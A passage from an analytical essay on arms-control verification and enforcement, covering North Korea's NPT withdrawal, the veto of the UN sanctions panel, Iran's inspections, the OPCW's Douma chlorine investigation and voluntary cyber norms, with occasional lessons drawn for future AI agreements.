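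The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because Kirgis also thought that the Council could impose sanctions if it found a threat to peace, even after a valid withdrawal. Either way, the decision rested with the Council, where China had a veto and again insisted on negotiations. In April 2003 the Council expressed "concern". In terms of the inequality set out earlier, the chance of detection had turned out to be high, and most governments believed the evidence, but the chance of action was close to zero.

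The treaty's members have never formally settled whether North Korea left. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, written during the 2026 review conference, reports that other parties do not recognise the exit as legally valid, but neither they nor the Security Council has issued an agreed statement on the question. At past conferences the chair kept North Korea's name plate behind the desk, neither displaying it nor discarding it. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, calls this a "dispiriting diplomatic charade".

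Several proposals aim to make withdrawal in bad faith less attractive. France wanted a state that leaves to stay answerable for earlier violations, and Germany wanted to bar withdrawal by a state in breach. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left, suggested that the Security Council decide the consequences in advance, for instance by ruling that a withdrawal notice from a state already found in breach is a threat to peace. Council members might agree on this more easily before they know whose ally it would affect. So far the Council has passed only a non-binding resolution, in 2009. Eleven states were still raising the subject in the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024).

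Ford, a former American official, blames Russia and China for tolerating proliferation that mainly troubles the United States. He adds that many non-aligned states regard the treaty as unequal and do not want it to become harder to leave. Even he would not deny a country such as Estonia or Taiwan the right to leave and arm itself if American alliances collapsed and Russia or China were about to invade it. Any exit clause has to allow for such a case, including the one Finke (2026) recommends in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which requires four months' notice.

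### Bad faith or a broken bargain

Some analysts think that North Korea never meant to keep the Agreed Framework and that its secret enrichment proves it was buying time. Others think both sides cheated, since the United States delivered what it had promised late or not at all.

38 North's *Bad History* (2017), an essay on a website that specialises in North Korea, makes the second case. North Korea started warning in 1997 that it would not be bound if Washington broke its word, and only then began to acquire enrichment equipment from Pakistan and elsewhere. In October 2002 it offered to give up enrichment in return for recognition and a promise of non-aggression. The American envoy, James Kelly, had orders to read from a script and could not explore the offer. The essay's argument depends heavily on this order of events, which is hard to confirm because of North Korea's secrecy.

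Harrison (2005), in *Did North Korea Cheat?*, went further and accused the Bush administration of distorting the evidence on enrichment. That position became harder to defend in 2010, when the discovery of an enrichment plant surprised many analysts with how far it had progressed (The American Prospect, 2010). But the plant does not show how far the programme had got by 2002.

Christopher Lawrence argues in *Normalization by Other Means* (2020) that both camps misread the deal as a bribe. Fossil-fuel power stations would have been cheaper and quicker to build, yet North Korea asked for light-water reactors, which it could not fuel or run without continual Western help. Lawrence thinks this dependence was the purpose, because neither side could trust the other's promises about the distant future and a shared reactor project would have tied them together physically. American critics who saw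 the reactors as a reward for bad behaviour then made it politically impossible to pay for them.

The false declaration of 1992 came before any of these American promises, so broken promises cannot explain it. But North Korea also left five or six bombs' worth of plutonium in stored fuel, under inspection, for eight years. It let its two unfinished reactors decay beyond repair, although the United States estimated that they could have produced enough plutonium for 30 bombs a year. A government that simply wanted a bomb as soon as possible would hardly have done this. North Korea seems to have kept the bargain at the sites under inspection while hedging elsewhere, which in Stedman's terms is closer to a greedy spoiler than a total one.

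If so, the American response in 2002 was damaging. Stopping the oil removed North Korea's main immediate benefit from the freeze, and nothing replaced it as a restraint. By 38 North's count, North Korea went from less than one bomb's worth of separated plutonium to enough for seven to nine bombs in six years. But continuing the shipments would have meant rewarding a state that Washington believed it had just caught cheating.

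### How the UN lost its sanctions monitors

The Security Council imposed sanctions five days after North Korea's first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and tightened them repeatedly until 2017. Governments enforce them at their own ports, banks and borders. A committee of Council members oversees the sanctions and makes decisions by consensus. From 2009, a Panel of Experts, which eventually had eight members, did most of the investigating. It used satellite images, shipping records and information from governments to trace oil smuggling, arms sales and cyber theft. The panel could not punish anyone, but it published the names of ships and companies that it believed had broken the rules.

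The Council had to vote about once a year to renew the panel's mandate. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia vetoed. Russia's ambassador said that the panel had become a tool of Western governments and relied on poor evidence, that sanctions without an end date did nothing for peace, and that the Council had rejected Russia's request to review them regularly. That request was not unreasonable, but Russia had voted for many of these sanctions, and by 2024 it was accused of breaking them by buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. In April, during the panel's last weeks, its monitors reported that debris from a missile that had hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv was North Korean.

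The sanctions remain in force. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the reporting. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. No veto can close the team, so it is a version of Stedman's departing train. But it has no UN mandate, and its only members are the United States and its partners, so Russia can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a panel that had included a Russian expert.

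The panel was vulnerable because its monitoring stopped unless the Council voted to continue it, so one veto was enough to end it. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had chosen the opposite default.

### Iran inside the treaty

In 2002, an exiled opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear work (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). IAEA inspectors then found violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Iran has always said its programme is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

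Iran's nuclear program faced sabotage as well as sanctions. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 enrichment centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. Assassins killed several nuclear scientists. These attacks slowed the program but did not end it, and one may have backfired. Days after an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet.

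The 2015 deal achieved more while it lasted. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. President Trump left the deal in 2018, arguing that it was too weak and ignored Iran's missiles and regional conduct. Iran at first kept to the limits, as IAEA reports confirmed, but began to exceed them as American sanctions tightened. This suggests that inspections and sanctions relief could restrain Iran, though the evidence covers only a few years.

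The deal also contained "snapback", a procedure under which the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions came back in September. Russia and China say the step was invalid, and the procedure could not make these two major powers enforce the sanctions.

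On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States then joined in, bombing the main enrichment sites. Both countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

As of November 2026, Iran remains a member of the treaty and accepts that it has inspection duties. That month it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, calls access "Iran's legal obligation" in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France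 and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran's envoy replied that the criticism reverses cause and effect and blames the victim, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

Some Iranian politicians want to follow North Korea out of the treaty. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) describes a September bill to withdraw. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports that another member of parliament, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said higher officials had directed that Iran stay. He thinks Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, because announcing an exit before then would hurt Iran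 without protecting it. His reasoning suggests that staying in a treaty is not proof of good faith.

### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it and try to adopt a final document by consensus. In May 2026 they failed for the third consecutive time. The main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused to accept it, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected sites. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons had also been removed, apparently because Russia objected.

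The United States then proposed adopting the part about improving future reviews as a separate decision. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that Russia and China opposed this, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds Iran. Other states share the blame. The five recognised nuclear powers had worked together to remove firm commitments on their own disarmament, and the United States itself had blocked consensus in 2015. The treaty's obligations still stand, but its members could not agree on any text about North Korea or Iran, their two hardest cases.

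### Does bombing inspected sites work?

The argument for force is that it delays a state that has already decided to cheat. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. Israel's destruction of a secret Syrian reactor in 2007 is probably a better example, since Syria never rebuilt it.

It is unknown how long the strikes on Iran delayed its nuclear program, partly because they interrupted inspections. Before the war Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon, so the stock could supply about ten after further enrichment. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but they have not seen it since the bombing. Iran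 had also just told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the attacks began. The IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

Critics of the strikes argue that other governments will learn from them to keep inspectors out, since a list of declared sites can also serve as a list of targets. Iran's complaints about the confidentiality of IAEA information are consistent with this argument, though a state with something to hide would also have reason to make them. Iran had been restricting inspections since 2021, and the bombing ended the partial access that inspectors still had to the main sites.

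Evidence about other countries is thinner, because governments don't announce a decision to keep a site undeclared. Iraq is the closest precedent. Israel bombed an inspected Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq stayed in the treaty while it built a secret programme that inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. North Korea's foreign ministry drew a broader lesson from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, saying that only a powerful military deterrent could prevent war.

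Both claims may well be true. Force can set back a programme, most clearly when it destroys a hidden plant that the owner cannot easily replace. Attacking sites that inspectors already visit also delays the programme, but outsiders lose knowledge of it and can no longer measure the delay. A government considering sabotage of a rival's declared AI data centres would face a similar trade-off.

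## Syria, Russia and the chemical weapons inspectors

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and, according to a series of international investigations, went on using chemical weapons for years. Inspectors were fairly good at detecting the attacks. Syria always denied the attacks, and both it and its ally Russia disputed the evidence, the inspectors' honesty and their right to name an attacker.

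### A declaration with gaps

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and in September the two powers agreed on a plan. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these left the country in June 2014, during the civil war, and the OPCW announced in January 2016 that their destruction was complete. Stedman had thought that a spoiler's patron could be a source of leverage, and Russia provided that leverage over Syria in 2013.

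The plan covered only what Syria declared. OPCW specialists kept finding discrepancies in the declaration, and Syria amended it more than a dozen times. By the time President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in December 2024, the specialists had raised 26 questions about the declaration and settled only seven.

Chlorine was a separate problem because the convention does not ask states to give it up. Industry makes about 65 million tonnes of it a year, and it counts as a chemical weapon only if someone uses it, or means to use it, as one. Reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014, while the declared stockpile was still leaving Syria. Limits on AI would face the same difficulty, since the chips that train a forbidden model also do ordinary work.

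### Finding a chemical and naming the attacker

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but the mission had no authority to say who had used them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. Russia voted in favor. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State for two attacks with mustard gas.

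The team's most important case was Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town where sarin killed more than 80 people on 4 April 2017. The team found by-products in the samples that matched the process Syria had used to make its declared stockpile. Samples that the Syrian government itself handed over also contained sarin.

The team's mandate was due to expire in November. On 24 October, two days before the team was to report on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed an extension, saying that the Council should read the findings first. The findings blamed Syria. Russia vetoed two more draft extensions, on 16 and 17 November, and the team closed.

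Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town, had relied on samples other people collected, and had taken none at the airbase the aircraft was said to have flown from. This was all true, although the UN considered the town too dangerous to visit. Only four of the Council's fifteen members supported Russia's own draft, which would have kept the team going but made it redo the case. A government that mainly wanted better methods could have let the team continue and argued about methods afterwards. One veto was enough to end the team, and later to end the panel on North Korean sanctions.

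Analysts whom the OPCW later consulted saw a possible link between the team's closure and a rise in reported chemical attacks in early 2018. The government also began a major offensive in eastern Ghouta that February, which could explain the rise just as well.

### Two cylinders in Douma

On the evening of 7 April 2018 Syrian forces were attacking Douma, the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta. Residents found a yellow gas cylinder on the rooftop balcony of a building where 43 people had died. Another lay on a bed on the top floor of an empty building nearby. The rebels negotiated their surrender the next morning. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian military sites in response to the suspected chemical attack, before any inspector had reached the town.

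Inspectors reached the rooftop cylinder on 21 April and the bedroom cylinder on 25 April. By then Russian military police controlled the area. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It's Time to Assign Blame* says Russia and Syria probably tried to impede the investigation. The two governments blamed the delay on security, and gunmen had in fact fired on a UN team that went ahead to check the route.

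Russia's account changed. On 9 April Russian officers reported that they had found no trace of chemical weapons and no victims. Russian and Syrian officials then said the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in rebel areas, had staged the scene with Western help. Later in April Russia brought Syrian witnesses to The Hague to say there had been no attack. By May 2019 Russia no longer disputed that the cylinders might have contained chlorine, but it still disputed how they had got there.

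In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It found no evidence of nerve agents. Russia rejected the report and repeated its claim that the White Helmets had staged the attack, according to The National.

### Attribution by majority vote

By then the OPCW's members had voted to let the organisation itself identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The convention asks members to seek consensus, but if they cannot reach it within 24 hours, two-thirds of those voting can decide. The vote, on 27 June 2018, passed by 82 to 24, or 77 percent. If the convention had required consensus, any one of the 24 could have blocked the decision.

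Russia argued that the decision exceeded the organisation's powers, since only the Security Council could assign blame, and that it amounted to a treaty amendment, which a single member can block. The argument has some basis, because the convention does not provide for a standing attribution team. But the convention already requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapons, so the new power was a fairly modest extension.

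The Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. Its first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that members of the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017, as Rappler reported. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and hold office, the first time they had done this to a member.

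The votes are a rough measure of how far the campaign against the inspectors had succeeded. Most states that took a position believed the inspectors, or were at least willing to act as if they did. But fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members voted for the suspension. The penalty was also mild, and Russia could still veto anything stronger, such as UN sanctions. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after 2018, though by then Assad had retaken most of the territory he was fighting for.

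### The dissenting inspectors

The most damaging criticism came from inside the OPCW. In May 2019 a group of academics published a leaked "Engineering Assessment" by Ian Henderson, a South African engineer on the OPCW's staff. He concluded that there was "a higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that an aircraft had dropped them. The final report on Douma had not mentioned his assessment.

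WikiLeaks then published internal messages and drafts. In an email from June 2018, Brendan Whelan, an inspector who had worked on the case, complained that managers' edits to a draft misrepresented the evidence. He pointed out that the samples contained only tiny amounts of the chlorine compounds. The leaks also included notes of a meeting at which toxicologists doubted that chlorine could have caused the victims' symptoms.

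Outside critics had made related complaints. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* objects that the inspectors considered no competing explanation and merged all witness testimony into one account without discussing its gaps and discrepancies. These were reasonable criticisms of how the 2019 report set out its reasoning.

The OPCW's inquiry into the leaks, published in February 2020, said that Henderson, its "Inspector A", had not been a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had played a minor supporting role. It also said that Whelan, "Inspector B", had left in August 2018, before much of the analysis was done. The director-general, Fernando Arias, said that the two men were not whistleblowers and had refused to accept that the evidence did not support their views. Their defenders dispute this. The Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW's attacks on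 Douma whistleblowers*, published on a partisan American site, describes Henderson as a veteran official, calls the OPCW's account of his role inconsistent, and alleges that American officials pressed the organisation over Douma in the summer of 2018.

The inquiry was about breaches of confidentiality, so it did not test Henderson's calculations. Whether he formally belonged to the mission had no bearing on whether a cylinder could have made the hole. In October 2020, Western governments led a vote in the Security Council against hearing José Bustani, who wanted to speak in support of the dissenters. Bustani was the OPCW's first director-general until 2002, when the United States successfully campaigned to remove him. Refusing to hear him probably helped the people who were alleging a cover-up.

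The dispute over Whelan continued for years, and in late 2025 a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ordered the OPCW to withdraw its sanction against him and pay damages. Whelan (2026) presents the ruling as the end of a fight over a "Douma chemical cover-up", although he concedes that it was not an absolute win. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) points out that the case was about the OPCW's disciplinary procedures, not what had happened in Douma. An inspectorate can evidently be right about the evidence and still give its opponents a grievance by treating a dissenter unfairly.

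### How the 2023 report answered the objections

The Investigation and Identification Team replied to the technical objections in January 2023, almost four years after the leak. Its report, OPCW (2023), draws on 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples and ten outside experts. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped both cylinders.

Chlorine gas breaks down within hours, so the chemists looked for the compounds it leaves behind. Chlorine atoms attach one at a time to phenols, a family of compounds found in many materials. Household bleach can add three chlorine atoms to a phenol, but no published study shows it adding a fourth, which takes chlorine gas at high concentration. Laboratories found the four-chlorine compound in concrete from the room below the rooftop cylinder, and in paint and a pillow cover near the cylinder in the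 bedroom. The compound also occurs as an impurity in a wood-preserving pesticide, but these samples did not contain the pesticide's main ingredient.

The pattern also counters Whelan's point about tiny amounts. Inspectors found heavily chlorinated phenols close to the rooftop cylinder, only lightly chlorinated ones on the street outside, and no reportable level of either in a control sample from 20 metres away. To fake this with bleach, someone would have had to apply different strengths in different places and guess what the inspectors would sample. Conifer wood from both buildings also contained a pair of compounds that chlorine gas produces together. Perhaps the best single argument against staging is that scientists did not generally know of this marker until the Douma investigation revealed it, so a forger would hardly have planted it.

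Henderson argued against an air drop using a simulation that assumed a fall of at least 500 metres. From that height, the rooftop cylinder should have gone right through the concrete. It had not, so he inferred that someone had put it in an existing hole. The OPCW's new experts replied that he had given no reason for the 500-metre minimum, and that his result ruled out only a high drop. They ran almost 80,000 simulations and found that a fall of about 175 metres fitted the damage to both buildings.

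They also tested whether someone could have thrown the bedroom cylinder from the taller building next door. Breaking through the roof required a speed of at least 50 metres per second. The neighbouring building was less than 16 metres higher, and ignoring air resistance, an object that falls 16 metres reaches only about 18 metres per second, compared with about 59 for a fall of 175 metres. When contractors dropped a replica from 16 metres onto a copy of the roof, it did not go through.

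Henderson had also argued that the bedroom cylinder could not have fitted through the hole with its valve intact. The hole was 166 centimetres long, and the experts estimated that the cylinder and its metal frame measured 167.5 centimetres before impact. But the impact had bent the fins and torn the tail of the frame, reducing the length to about 150 centimetres. His remaining objection was that the bed was not under the hole. The experts could show only that the cylinder might have bounced off the floor, turned over and landed on the bed. This is their weakest answer, but the cylinder's odd position is a much smaller problem for the air-drop theory than the chemistry is for the theory that the scene was staged.

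The team gave anonymised accounts of symptoms from 55 people to a toxicologist who was new to the case. The toxicologist found them consistent with a sudden, very large dose of chlorine. In computer models, the gas cut off escape from the third floor in about 20 seconds and from the second in about a minute. Many victims had probably climbed towards the cylinder, because residents had learned to leave basements and go upstairs in a gas attack. By the report's own account, none of the symptoms is unique to chlorine, so the medical evidence alone would prove little.

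To identify the attacker, the team used witness accounts and flight observations. Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight observers recorded five Mi-8/17 helicopters leaving Dumayr, a base used by the Syrian army's Tiger Forces, between 19:00 and 19:23. They also recorded five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. Only Syria and Russia controlled the airspace, and the team found no conclusive evidence that anyone but the Syrian air force was flying those helicopters. Russia had argued that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns, for fear of ground fire. The team replied that this flight took place after sunset, and that the anti-aircraft missile system the rebels had captured was apparently out of use.

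The team could not establish who gave the order, or whether there were one or two helicopters. Syria refused it access to the sites and did not answer its questions. In July 2021 Syria reported that an air strike had destroyed both cylinders, which it had earlier promised to keep secure. Russia told the team that its mandate was unlawful and sent no further evidence.

Some of the reasoning remains hard for outsiders to check because the OPCW has not published the three engineering studies commissioned for the 2019 report and keeps the witness statements confidential to protect people. Even so, the staging theory has very little support left. It requires two teams to have carried cylinders weighing almost 300 kilograms up the stairs of two buildings under bombardment, and then to have reproduced chemical traces that hardly anyone understood.

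### Protecting the evidence

On 13 April 2018, six days after the Douma attack, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, beside the OPCW's headquarters. They had equipment for breaking into its wireless network in the boot of a rented car. The OPCW was then working on both the Douma attack and the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. The officers also planned to travel to Spiez in Switzerland, which has one of the laboratories that the OPCW uses. Russia said that they were on a routine trip.

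The next day Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Spiez laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent once held by Western armies, in a Salisbury sample. The OPCW explained that it had added a precursor of BZ to a control sample to check the laboratory's accuracy. Lavrov had presented a safeguard against error as evidence of a cover-up. An inspectorate can make this harder by describing its quality checks before anyone disputes a result.

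Other precautions worked better. OPCW inspectors keep a chain of custody, a continuous record of who has held each sample, so that an accused state cannot easily claim that somebody tampered with the evidence. The record also lets later investigators re-examine old samples. The 2023 team analysed a copper wire from the Douma building that had been in the OPCW's laboratory since May 2018, and found corrosion typical of chlorine gas. The convention also lets an inspected state keep part of each sample, or take a duplicate, and run its own tests.

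At least two laboratories normally analyse each important sample independently, and all of them must pass regular proficiency tests. The Douma team added a third laboratory, and for several questions it chose experts who had never worked on the case. Outsiders could also check the findings against open sources. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) compares the inspectors' findings with videos and photographs. Bellingcat's researchers had counted at least 34 bodies in this footage within days of the attack.

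Publishing the reasoning probably mattered as much as the laboratory work. The 2019 report gave a conclusion without openly weighing the alternatives, and critics supplied their own explanations. The 2023 report examined the staging theory in enough detail to set out what it would have required. Neither report could have persuaded Russia, but the states that had to vote needed reasons to believe one side. Inspectors of AI data centres could preserve sealed copies of computer logs and have several laboratories analyse them separately. They should also publish internal dissent with a reply, before someone leaks it.

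### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW. The organisation had information on more than 100 sites that the old government had never declared. On 26 May 2026 it reported that its staff and the Syrian authorities had uncovered a cache of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014.

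The OPCW's members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), published by the state news agency, reports that Syria handed over about 100,000 documents on the old programme in October.

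These finds show that Assad's declaration was false and that the OPCW's specialists were right to keep questioning it. They do not directly prove what happened in Douma, because hidden aerial bombs are a different weapon from improvised chlorine cylinders. The new government also has an obvious interest in blaming the old one, although the OPCW checked the bombs itself. Medics who had publicly denied the Douma attack while Assad was in power gave more directly relevant evidence in early 2025, when they told the news agency AFP that security officials had forced them to deny it. The 2023 team had already received reliable reports of threats against medical staff.

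At Sverdlovsk, outsiders could establish the truth only after the government responsible had gone. In Syria, an international body named the government as responsible while it was still in power, and what has emerged since supports the inspectors. The documents may now help establish who gave the order, which the Douma team could not determine.

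## Cyber norms that states endorsed and then broke

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors who can examine an attack and, since 2018, name the state responsible. No equivalent inspectorate exists for cyberattacks, and the UN's norms on them are voluntary. In June 2015 experts from 20 governments, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed on eleven norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Six months later hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Western governments eventually blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU.

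### The eleven norms of 2015

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015) describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding. One asks states not to carry out or knowingly support computer activity that violates international law and either "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or stops it from serving the public. Others ask states not to attack each other's computer emergency response teams and not to let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts online. The United States proposed the norms on infrastructure and emergency teams, according to CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report*.

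The UN General Assembly then called on all states "to be guided" by the report, coincidentally on 23 December 2015, the day of the Ukrainian blackout. ICT4Peace's *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019) describes government support for the norms as close to universal.

The infrastructure norm gives an accused state several ways to argue that it complied. The norm covers only acts that intentionally cause damage and already violate international law, and governments disagree about how that law applies online. Each state also decides which of its own infrastructure counts as critical.

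### The Ukrainian blackout and NotPetya

According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the intruders hit three regional electricity companies within half an hour. They had probably obtained valid login details beforehand, and they used remote access to open the circuit breakers. They then wiped computers, disabled communication devices at substations and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, apparently to slow the repairs. The American team in Ukraine interviewed staff at six organisations but could not independently examine the technical evidence.

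Ukraine's security service blamed Russia, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*. The energy ministry traced the attackers to a Russian internet provider but did not directly accuse the Russian government (IBTimes UK's *Ukraine suspects Russia is behind cyberattacks on its power grid*). Britain named a unit of the GRU in February 2020 (Computing's *UK blames Russia's GRU for cyber attacks targeting Georgia*), and American prosecutors charged six GRU officers that October. CISA did not add Russia's name to its alert until July 2021, five and a half years after the attack.

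NotPetya did far more damage. On 27 June 2017, this data-destroying malware, disguised as ransomware, spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) reports that three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion. One of them, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. CyberScoop cites estimates of up to $10 billion in losses worldwide. Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia in February 2018.

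Russia denies both attacks. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the accusation over NotPetya groundless and part of a Russophobic campaign, and pointed out that Russian companies had suffered too. This is weak evidence of innocence, because the malware spread by itself and its creators evidently could not control where it went. No court has tested the American case, because Russia has not handed over the officers. In the same indictment, American prosecutors accuse the officers' unit of targeting the OPCW's investigation of the Skripal poisoning.

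### Why signing cost little

The difficulty was convincing other governments of who had caused a blackout and getting them to act. The detection part of the inequality from the first section was not a problem, because a blackout is obvious without inspectors.

Investigators rarely find one decisive piece of proof. The American security company FireEye explained in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that it attributes intrusions by accumulating smaller clues. Its analysts look at the hackers' tools, software language settings, working hours and rented servers, and at the kind of data they want. A careful attacker can fake some of these clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, which the American indictment attributes to the same GRU unit, contained code imitating a North Korean group's. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages, but they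 seldom publish it, so governments often announce a conclusion and ask others to trust it.

The 2015 report also states that accusations "should be substantiated" and that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. This is a sensible safeguard, because hackers often route attacks through third countries. But the experts set no standard of proof and appointed nobody to apply one, so an accused state such as Russia can call any amount of published evidence insufficient.

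The norms also carry no penalty. Any collective punishment would need the approval of the Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes. The OPCW's members, by contrast, could at least suspend Syria's vote. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes accountability for breaches as limited, which understates the problem. A government that intended to keep attacking power grids gave up almost nothing by endorsing the norms, and it could still cite them against its rivals.

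### The US-China pledge on commercial theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for economic advantage. The pledge still allowed spying for national security. Unlike the UN norms, it was backed by a threat. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial espionage, and in the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington the press reported that Obama was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

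FireEye's *Redline Drawn* tracked 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests, from early 2013 to the middle of 2016. It counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations and the rest mostly in 25 other countries. The data came from breaches FireEye's staff had investigated, networks they monitored and alerts from the company's products. FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

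FireEye could see little beyond its own customers. Companies often discover a break-in months after it starts, so its counts for the last few months are probably too low. The total also mixes government and corporate victims, although the pledge covered only theft for commercial gain. Still, the drop is probably too large for these problems to fully explain. An American official was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying (NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*).

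The purpose of a theft is often unclear, too. FireEye saw groups gather files on navigation technology, which could help either a Chinese manufacturer or the Chinese military.

The pledge cannot have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. The indictment of the five officers fits that date best. The threat of sanctions came in 2015, so it may explain the pledge and a further dip before Xi's visit, but not the original fall. Of China's military reforms, Xi's campaign against corruption, which discouraged officers from using state resources for their own ends, began early enough to matter, but his reorganisation of the army's cyber forces came only at the end of 2015. FireEye thought that reform, public exposure and American pressure had all contributed, and that the pledge was part of a longer change.

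The remaining explanation is that Chinese hackers got better at hiding. FireEye described the threat in 2016 as smaller but more focused, and saw one group replace its tools after a report exposed them. It found no coordinated change in methods across the groups. This is only weak evidence against the stealth explanation, because FireEye could not count the break-ins it had missed.

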